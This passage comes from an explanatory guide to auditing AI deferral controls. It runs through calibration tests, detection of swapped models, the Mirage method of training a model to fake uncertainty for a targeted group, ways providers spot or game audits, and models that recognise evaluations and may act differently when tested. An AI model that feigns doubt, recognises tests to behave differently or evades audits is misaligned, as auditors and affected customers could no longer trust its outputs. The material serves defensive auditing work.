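Cases can also be grouped by the equipment that produced them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's AI for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). At the thresholds the researchers had chosen, the AI flagged 10.9% of women for further examination when the images came from a newer machine and 6.3% when they came from an older one by the same manufacturer. Because of such differences, Blum, Morant and colleagues (*AI performance varies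 considerably across mammography devices*, 2026) compared one general threshold with separate thresholds for three devices. An insurance broker might similarly separate scanned letters from online forms.

### What the provider returns

If the insurer returns a confidence score with every decision, the broker can test the threshold directly. The insurer says it decides claims automatically only at 0.90 or above, so one automatic decision with a score of 0.84 would disprove this. The broker can run this test without knowing the correct decisions, but it must rule out rounding and confirm that the returned score is the one the software compares with the threshold.

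The number of claims this takes depends on what share of them falls between the real threshold and the advertised one. In the insurer's data, 20% of claims scored from 0.8 up to 0.9. If the insurer had quietly lowered its threshold to 0.8, a random sample of 14 claims would have a 95% chance of including one that exposed the change. If it had lowered the threshold to 0.89 and only 2% of claims fell in the gap, the broker would need 149 claims for the same chance.

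A system can pass this check even if its score ranks answers backwards, as DeepSeek-R1's did in Cacioli's test. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four other families stated higher confidence in answers they had made up than in correct ones, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. (A provider can also return scores that are deliberately false, which the next section covers.)

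Many interfaces return only a status such as "decided" or "referred". The broker then cannot check the figure of 0.90 but can still check whether the insurer defers harder claims more often. Suppose the assessors disagreed about 250 of the claims and agreed at once about the other 250. If the insurer defers 55% of the contested claims and 25% of the others, the 30-point gap is far too large to be chance, since its standard error is about 4 points. Equal rates would suggest deferral has little to do with difficulty.

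However, an insurer that referred every long claim might produce the same gap. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, showed how easily this kind of shortcut can pass for a real measure of uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question from a small model and measured how much the answers disagreed in meaning. On invented arithmetic problems, this disagreement predicted the model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Ranking the same problems by their number of digits and operations, which a simple text search can count without using a model, gave AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830 respectively.

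The researchers repeated the comparison on 250 school maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.649 for difficulty, even though the difficulty ranking had an unfair advantage because it was based on the number of steps in the worked solution. Disagreement's AUROC was similarly high on both sets of problems, at about 0.83 to 0.87, and only the comparison with difficulty showed that the ten samples added nothing on the arithmetic problems.

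The broker can use this baseline by trying to predict the insurer's deferrals from each claim's length, amount and number of attachments. If these features predict almost all the deferrals, the broker has no evidence that the system estimates its own uncertainty. The test needs more than a handful of claims. In the same study, a signal that looked promising on 15 questions, with an AUROC of 0.602 to 0.630, fell to chance level on 100.

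If the insurer returns only a final decision, without saying whether the model or a reviewer made it, the broker can test little beyond the total error rate. Its clients care most about that rate, but the broker cannot tell which errors came from the model and which from the reviewers. Response times are a hint at best, since a decision that arrives the next day may have waited overnight in an automated queue.

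### The missing comparison

Even if it can see every deferral, the broker does not know what the model would have answered on the deferred claims. Two very different systems can therefore look the same from outside:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided automatically | 600 | 600 |
| Errors among them | 6 | 6 |
| Claims deferred | 400 | 400 |
| Errors the model would have made on these | 74 | 4 |

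Insurer A is the one from the earlier example. Insurer B has a better model, which is wrong on 1% of all claims, and defers 40% of them at random. Both have 60% coverage and 1% selective risk. A's deferrals stop 74 mistakes, while B sends reviewers 396 claims that its model would have got right. Comparing hard and easy claims would reveal the flaw in B's deferrals if B deferred at random, but not if it deferred long claims instead.

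The broker can recover some of the missing answers by submitting deferred claims again, either unchanged or in different words. Suppose it rewords 200 deferred claims three times each, and 40 of them receive an automatic decision at least once. If six of those 40 decisions are wrong, the error rate is 15%, compared with about 1% for the claims the system decided straight away. This would suggest that deferral catches mistakes. But the 40 claims probably lie close to the deferral threshold, and the broker still doesn't know how the system would have decided the other 160.

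Rewording test cases can also reveal a control that depends on particular words. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that searched text for phrases suggesting danger, contradiction or missing information to decide when to escalate. The search rules matched all 30 phrases chosen to trigger them but none of the 30 paraphrases. For example, they matched "shortness of breath" but not the medical term "dyspnea".

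A tester who can write the model's prompt has a better option, which is to ask the same questions with and without permission to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. So although GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, most of the answers it withheld would have been correct. (The underlying answers did not stay exactly the same, but in 82% of cases its original choice was still its favourite among the real options.)

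The researchers also estimated that GPT-4o, which had been given no threshold, was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. The change from declining to answering was gradual, so the model answered some questions below 77% and declined some above it.

The tester can also state a threshold in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed adding such confidence targets to benchmarks. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and explains that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

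*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. At a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, so guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. (At 0.75 the cost is 3 points; the paper's figure of 2 is a slip.) By asking the same question at several targets, a tester can find the point at which the model stops answering. A target of 0 asks for its best guess and so may produce the missing answer.

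This works only if the model responds to the target, and many models do not. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier attempt to train a model to follow such targets, and found that the model abstained almost equally often at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The paper traced the failure to a training step that rescales the rewards within each group of sampled answers. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size, which was the only difference between one target and another.

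After they removed that step and stabilised the rewards, the model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so even a model trained for the purpose fell well short of the 90% target.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model declines to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that instructions that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A tester who tries only one wording may wrongly conclude that a model can't follow a threshold.

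All these prompts test the model more than the provider's control. The insurer's claim form has no field for a confidence target, and its software may decide what to defer after the model has answered. Testing the model alone can therefore suggest, but not prove, what the insurer's system does.

### How well language models choose what to escalate

Researchers can supply the missing comparison by making the model commit to an answer before it decides whether to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models this way, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking and whether readers would call a comment toxic. Each model usually also received a hint stating how accurate a simple rule was for that kind of case. After making its prediction, the model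 saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

The researchers then worked out how accurate the hint had to be before a model escalated only half the time. This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if the rule were always right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than that of GPT-5-mini, a larger model in the same family.

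They also compared the models' apparent estimates of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy. In 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, the models overestimated their accuracy. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some toxic comments. This is another reason for the broker to report results by type of claim.

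Some models chose better between acting and escalating when told how much worse a mistake was than an escalation. When a wrong decision counted as four times as bad as an escalation, the best rule was to escalate below 75% accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without being told this ratio, 63.9% when told it, and 78.8% when told it and allowed to reason at length. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini from 64.7% to 87.1%. An insurer that changes its prompt or reduces the model's reasoning time to save money may therefore change which cases the system defers, even if the model stays the same.

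Telling models the accuracy in a hint makes the task easier than it would be in most real systems. Zheng and colleagues did not give models this information in their clinic study. They wrote a clean version of each scenario, then changed one thing at a time by removing an important fact, adding an outdated summary, introducing a contradiction, or having a danger sign arrive after the request. Because the rest of the case stays the same, this shows whether a model reacts to the change.

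| Model | Right action, clean version | Right action, contradictory information | Required escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% |

These figures come from runs in which the prompt told the models to check for these problems and warned that a missed escalation was worse than an unnecessary one. The warning reduced the share of required escalations that Gemma-3-4B made from 64% to 52%, because the model requested clarification instead. In several failures, the model's explanation identified the danger, but the model did not escalate. For example, one model identified symptoms of an overactive thyroid in a patient who wanted a refill of thyroid medicine, but responded with a question instead of escalating.

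The models were small, and stronger ones may well do better, but the paired design is useful for any model. The broker could submit a straightforward water-damage claim and, some weeks later, the same claim with a plumber's invoice dated before the leak. If the insurer automatically pays both, its system has missed a contradiction that should have sent the second claim to a person. Such pairs belong in a separate part of the test because they would otherwise distort the estimate of selective risk on ordinary claims.

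### When the threshold moves

A test result applies to the system as it was when it was tested. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a decision model whose operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining the model. To reconstruct a decision later, an auditor would need a record of the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final routing, none of which the broker normally has.

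A model update can have the same effect as a new threshold, because the same case may get a different score. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this by running 117,709 old mammograms from Norway's breast screening programme through two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The newer version was better overall. It gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the older version.

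The programme also had 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening that had not found them. The older version gave 90 of these the top score and the newer version 89, but 23 cancers moved up to the top score and 24 dropped out of it. A rule based on the top score would therefore have led to a different result for almost a quarter of these women. A retest should include some of the same cases, because comparing only the totals would miss these changes.

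A threshold can also become wrong when neither it nor the model changes. Kelly and colleagues used data from 2016 to set the thresholds for Google's mammography AI, then tested the AI at two British screening services in 2023 without letting it affect patients' care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The women and the images had changed since 2016. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds about two weeks in, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Results also varied so much from week to week that a gradual shift would have been hard to spot.

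These cases need different retests. If the broker resubmits the same claims and the results change, the cause must be in the insurer's system. To check whether new customers or new kinds of damage have made the threshold unsuitable, the broker needs new claims with new reference answers.

How often to retest depends on how often systems change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 language model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For six providers, they reported between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. If changes occur at random and average two a year, the chance of at least one between consecutive tests is 39% with quarterly testing and about 4% with weekly testing.

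Few testers could afford 500 new labelled claims every week, but a weekly check can be much smaller. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues showed in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that the inputs most sensitive to a change in a model are those for which two outputs are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change can affect which one it produces. They found such inputs by repeating short prompts and keeping those that did not always produce the same output. Their method detected changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that needs only the outputs.

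The broker can do the same with claims that the insurer sometimes decides and sometimes defers, or that switch after a slight rewording. Suppose it keeps 50 claims close to the threshold and learns that about 5% switch between "decided" and "referred" from one week to the next when nothing has changed. Eight or more switches in a week would happen by chance less than once in 200 weeks, so the broker should treat that many as an alarm. It should count switches in both directions, as the Norwegian example shows. This check does not need reference answers.

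Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A broker that runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that avoids this problem with sequential statistics, which accumulate evidence over time and remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

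The broker could reasonably check the 50 claims every week and run a full test with new claims every quarter. It should also run the full test after an alarm, after any update the insurer announces, and when its mix of claims changes noticeably, for instance after a flood.

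## Providers that fake uncertainty, swap models or recognise tests

The broker's tests assume that a low confidence score reflects real doubt, that the model named in the contract is the one that answers, and that the system handles test claims like any other claims. The broker cannot check these assumptions, and a provider can violate any of them and still pass the tests described so far.

### Doubt on purpose

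Suppose the lender from the first section would rather not lend to people under 35 with poor credit scores who want to renovate their homes. Refusing them all could look like discrimination. But if the model reports low confidence for these applicants, their applications go to a slow review with extra paperwork, and many applicants will give up. The lender's log then shows few refusals and many applications sent for review, which makes the lender look cautious.

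Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, warned of this abuse and built a training method, Mirage, to show that it works. Mirage takes a finished, well-calibrated model and trains it further. Outside the chosen group, it uses the ordinary training penalty, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Inside the group, it pulls the model's probabilities towards an almost even spread in which the right answer keeps a small lead. With *C* possible answers and a lead of *ε*, the target *t* gives

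- *ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C* to the right answer, and
- (1 − *ε*)/*C* to each wrong answer.

If *f*(*x*) stands for the probabilities the model gives for case *x*, and *f*(*y*|*x*) for the one it gives to the right answer *y*, training minimises the average of

- −log *f*(*y*|*x*) for cases outside the group, and
- KL(*f*(*x*) ‖ *t*) for cases inside it.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they are identical. For a loan model with two possible answers and *ε* = 0.2, the target is 60% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one. The model still picks the right answer, but its confidence of about 0.60 is well below the lender's 0.90 threshold.

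The researchers tried Mirage on loan and income records and on two sets of images. One was CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures, which the model sorted into 20 broad categories. Mirage targeted the willows among the trees.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the borrower repay? | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 |
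| Does the person earn over $50,000? | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| What is in the picture? (CIFAR-100) | Willows | 1.0% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 |
| How old is the person in the photo? | White men | 22.9% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 |

An auditor who measures only accuracy sees nothing, because the answers hardly change. Even within the targeted loan group, accuracy went from 93.61% to 93.73%. Calibration error does rise, but the overall figure is a poor alarm. After Mirage, the loan model's error was 0.029, slightly lower than the 0.032 of the invented insurer's honest model. (The CIFAR-100 figure is odd. Changing the scores of 1% of cases can move this measure by at most 0.02, so either the retraining also disturbed the model's confidence in other pictures or the paper calculated the error differently.)

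The tests in the previous section would give the broker a hint at most. Comparing coverage between groups would show that the system defers young renovators unusually often, but the lender could reply that their applications are hard to judge. The broker could refute this by checking what the model would have answered on the deferred applications. If the model is right on 19 of 20 applications to which it gives a confidence of 60%, its reported uncertainty is almost certainly false, since a calibrated model would do that well only about once in 1,900 attempts. However, the broker needs the lender's help to see those answers, and a dishonest lender could supply invented scores.

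### Checking the doubt without seeing the model

Rabanser and colleagues' countermeasure, Confidential Guardian, uses a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that some hidden information has a certain property, without revealing anything else about it. Here the hidden information is the model, and the property is that its confidence agrees with its accuracy. The check has four steps:

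1. The lender commits to its model, which fixes the model cryptographically without disclosing it.
2. For each case in a reference set with known answers, the lender proves that the committed model really produces the probabilities it reports.
3. The lender proves which confidence band each case falls into and adds up the accuracy and confidence in each band, still in hidden form.
4. The auditor learns whether the gap between accuracy and confidence is within an agreed tolerance in every band.

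Checking every band matters because errors in a small group barely affect the overall average. In the loan experiment, the gap in the targeted band was 0.11, almost four times the overall calibration error. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the gap was 0.58.

The calibration check is also essential. Rabanser and colleagues prove that anyone can add neurons to an ordinary feed-forward network to shift its scores in a chosen region without changing any other outputs. A proof of correct computation would accept such a network, because it computes its falsely uncertain scores correctly.

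For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case on a laptop, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For the model that estimates ages, the reported figures were 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take nearly four days, even though the model is small by today's standards. A regulator could demand such proofs from a lender that uses a simple credit model, but they are much less practical for large models.

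The reference set also has to include enough of the affected people. Mirage became steadily harder to detect as the researchers removed more of the targeted cases from the set. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect therefore needs a broad set, preferably one the lender has never seen. A larger *ε* also makes Mirage harder to detect, but it weakens the attack because the targeted cases then look less different from the rest.

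The researchers treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of bad intent. An honest provider's model can also be badly calibrated, for example if the customers have changed since it was trained. The lender would still have a problem to fix, because its threshold would be deferring people whose outcomes the model predicts well.

The proof covers only the model the lender committed to. Unless the lender also proves that each live decision came from that model, it can pass the audit with a compliant model and use a different one for its customers.

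### Which model is answering?

Many providers say who or what receives the cases their AI defers. An insurer, for example, may say that it passes contested claims to a particular, more expensive language model. Substituting a cheaper model would save money on every contested claim, and the customer would still get a plausible answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the obvious substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a retrained version, or a quantised one, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A provider can also swap the model for only some requests, which is harder to detect.

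Some sellers probably swap models already. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They bought access to eight models from each of three services and sent questions designed to identify the model. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked like those of a different model. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two services answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with what looked like its ordinary chat model. A swap like that would make a promise to pass hard cases to a stronger model worthless.

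When the researchers tried the identification method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed swaps 5% of the time. At that rate, false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures. But a service can pass the identification test and still perform badly. The method identified all three sellers' "Gemini 2.5 Flash" as that model, yet their versions got about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

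The usual way to detect a swapped model is to send the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the named model, then test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) set this out as a statistical problem. The test doesn't require judging whether the answers are good.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a very cheap version. The tester asks the model to choose from a short list of, say, numbers, letters or colours. Language models favour some options when they make such "random" choices, and their preferences differ from model to model. The tester sends each of five prompts 50 times and compares how often each option appears with its frequency in 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the official service. For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives the probability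 that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. A formula then combines the five probabilities so that one very revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones.

The researchers tested 16 models in all 240 combinations of claimed model and substitute. For the four claimed models whose costs they analysed, an audit of 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048. In these tests, the provider used the substitute for every request.

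If a service swaps the model for only some requests, the same answers can show how many. Suppose the named model picks 7 in 60% of its answers and the substitute picks it in 20%. If the service picks 7 in 52%, the simplest explanation is that the substitute answered a fifth of the requests, because 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. Miao and colleagues apply this reasoning to all the options and prompts at once, and suggest using it to check how often a service uses a declared fallback model. In simulations, the estimates improved as the number of requests grew.

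Their calculation assumes that the service chooses the model regardless of the question, but a deferral control is supposed to send hard cases to the stronger model. Prompts like "Pick a number" are not hard cases, so they would probably never reach the model that the tester wants to identify. The tester would have to use questions that the system does hand over, and would have far fewer of those to compare.

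### When only one request in ten is swapped

Swapping a tenth of the requests saves less money but leaves nine genuine answers for every false one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the chance of catching this. Let *ε* now be the share of requests swapped, and *q* the probability that a swapped answer contains something the real model would practically never write. The chance of finding at least one such answer in *m* requests is

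1 − (1 − *ε* × *q*)^*m*.

If 10% of requests are swapped and *q* is 30%, 100 requests give a 95% chance of detecting the swaps. If the substitute is so similar to the original model that *q* is only 1%, the chance falls below 10%.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues tested the method from *Model Equality Testing* on mixtures of genuine answers and answers from a quantised Llama model. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. They also found that software differences between honest providers could trigger such tests.

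*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect swapped models. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of the real model, then ranks the service's answer among the others by how predictable its words are under the real model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks points to a swap. The method detected complete replacement and 4-bit quantisation better than rival methods in most comparisons, but it almost never detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

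The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) did much better at low rates. Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as how random its word choices are. These settings make all of a provider's answers slightly more or less likely under the real model, whereas a swap produces a few answers that are much less likely than the rest. The test adjusts for the general shift, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. It flags the provider if there are more of them than a local copy of the model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

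When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the chance of detecting the swap was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of original model, substitute and request type. The table shows some of these combinations.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
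| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

The result was still zero with 400 requests. On short answers, versions of the tests by Zhu and colleagues and from *Model Equality Testing* never detected the main substitutes at this rate. That comparison may favour the new test, because Mei and colleagues adapted the older tests themselves and set those tests' alarm levels high enough to tolerate all the legitimate settings. The new test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary honest services.

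The tester needs a copy of the claimed model to run this test, so it cannot be used on models whose developers do not release them. A clean result is also weak evidence if the provider may be trying to cheat the test. Mei and colleagues point to other work showing that a provider can forge a model's fingerprint.

The broker faces a more basic obstacle because the insurer's system adds its own instructions to every claim, may look things up in a database, and returns a decision instead of the model's raw text. Mei and colleagues' method flagged one honest service, which openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Miao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their test cannot tell a swapped model from an added instruction or tool. These methods suit a tester who can query the named model directly through the provider's service. The broker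 would have to ask the insurer for that access, or for an attestation from secure hardware, which a later section covers.

### When the system knows it is a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test, even with more precise instruments, would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

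The case led computer scientists to study "software doping", hidden functions that serve the manufacturer against the interests of users or society. In 2017 Pedro D'Argenio, Gilles Barthe and colleagues proposed a formal definition. The parties agree on a set of standard inputs, such as the official driving cycle. They also agree on how far another input may differ from these and how much the output may then change. If a drive that differs only slightly from the official cycle produces far higher emissions, the software has broken the agreement.

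The broker can use this idea by taking claims that the insurer might recognise from an earlier test, changing the names, dates and wording, and submitting them again. One different result means little, but if the system's error rate is 1% on the familiar versions and 5% on several hundred altered ones, the insurer should explain the difference.

An AI provider can recognise tests with very simple software. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares each incoming prompt with known test questions, sends any match to the genuine model, and sends everything else to a cheap one. Repetition can also reveal a test, because only a tester would ask a model to pick a number 50 times. Miao and colleagues accept that a service could spot their prompts. The broker's weekly check of the same 50 claims has the same weakness, since a dishonest insurer could store the old answers and return them.

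Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a real case in which a company monitored regulators' searches. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

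Language models can also recognise tests without any help from the provider. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro told them apart with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Newer models may well do better. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so, even if nobody at the company intended this. For example, it could escalate more carefully when a case looks like a test.

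### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious reply is to test covertly, as a mystery shopper does. The broker and the insurer could agree that up to 500 test claims will arrive at some point during the year, mixed with real claims and under ordinary client names. The insurer would know that a test was coming but would have to treat every claim as a possible part of it.

Covert claims also have to look ordinary. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid any unusual pattern that a provider could detect. It uses prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and sends each one only once. Mei and colleagues' test also works with ordinary prompts. However, Zhu and colleagues did not try their method against a provider who knew exactly how it worked. Such a provider might use the genuine model for the prompts that would expose a substitute.

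Sometimes the provider has to know about the audit, for instance because a regulator has ordered it. A dishonest provider then needs to change surprisingly few answers. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often a system gives two groups a favourable decision. The same arithmetic works for how often it defers them. If the gap exceeds the permitted limit, the provider must change at least

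(gap − limit) × size of the smaller group in the test

answers to pass. Suppose the audit has 400 cases, half from each group, and the gap is one percentage point too large. Then 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers are enough.

The auditor can try to catch this with "canaries", cases whose normal result it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the audit includes *k* canaries, the provider changes *m* of *n* answers, and a canary goes unrecognised with probability *r*, the chance that at least one canary exposes the change is

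1 − (1 − *r* × *m*/*n*)^*k*.

With five canaries, *r* = 0.8 and two changes among 400 answers, this is only 2%.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a much larger set of cases. The provider has to answer, say, 2,000 cases and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. Because the provider doesn't know which 400 count, it has to change answers across the whole set to manipulate the result. By the paper's formula, 220 changes would be enough for a 95% chance of passing, and an auditor using five canaries would detect that many changes 37% of the time.

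The true protection is probably weaker. The formula uses a cautious bound to give a number of changes that is *sufficient* for the provider to pass, so a provider could pass with fewer. The canaries are also still needed, because without them a provider could answer all 2,000 cases with a specially prepared model undetected. In experiments on credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, hiding the audit often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it helped little where one group was very small. In the hate speech data, where the smallest language group made up 8% of cases, detection remained unlikely even with 50 canaries.

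A tester can also skip test cases and use decisions that real customers have already received. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project asked volunteers to donate their credit reports so that researchers could study the country's largest credit bureau from outside. The bureau could not have treated those reports as test cases, because they were real when it issued them. The broker is well placed to do the same, since it could ask its clients for permission to use their past claims.

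Donated cases have no reference answers, so the broker's assessors still have to decide each one, ideally without seeing what the insurer decided. Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical, because people who feel badly treated have more reason to take part, which would exaggerate the error rate. A broker that uses all its clients' claims, or a random sample of them, avoids most of this problem.

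Combining the two kinds of evidence may be the most informative approach, much as the researchers compared Volkswagen's laboratory results with measurements on the road. Suppose the insurer's system makes three errors in 300 automatic decisions on announced test claims and 15 errors in 300 on donated claims of the same type and difficulty. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such comparisons. The broker could not tell from it whether the insurer's software or the model had recognised the test, but the 1% error rate from the announced test would no longer be a credible estimate of what customers experience.

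## Whether human reviewers really override

Deferral protects customers only if the reviewer sometimes overrules the model. At the insurer, a deferred claim might appear on an assessor's screen with "reject" already filled in. If the assessor confirms whatever is on the screen, the customer still gets the model's decision, just after a delay.

### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined this problem in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The TechDispatch adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, the power to override, and the intention to do the job properly. It adds that they need enough time and expertise. In the table below, the examples for information and working means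 refer to the invented lender from the first section, and the others come from the TechDispatch.

| Need | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| Authority | In 2020 an algorithm set school exam grades in the UK. The exam regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. |
| Information | The loan officer sees only a score and the word "refuse". |
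| Time | Social media moderators have seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. |
| Competence | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of partner violence. |
| Working means | The lender's letters follow the model's answer despite the officer's override. |
| Intention | Staff of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of welfare benefits, had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. |

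Reviewers can lack several of the things they need to override a system. From 2014 to 2019, software at Poland's public employment service sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear rules about when to do so. The screen also made it hard to judge whether the category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or even forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

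Automation bias can affect reviewers who have everything they need. The TechDispatch describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. Explaining the AI's recommendation may not help. In another experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for invented patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation.

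Reviewers may also share the system's faults. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

### Uber's risk team

Four drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud, in one of the best-known disputes over nominal oversight. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, says Uber argued that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said the team's protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's findings.

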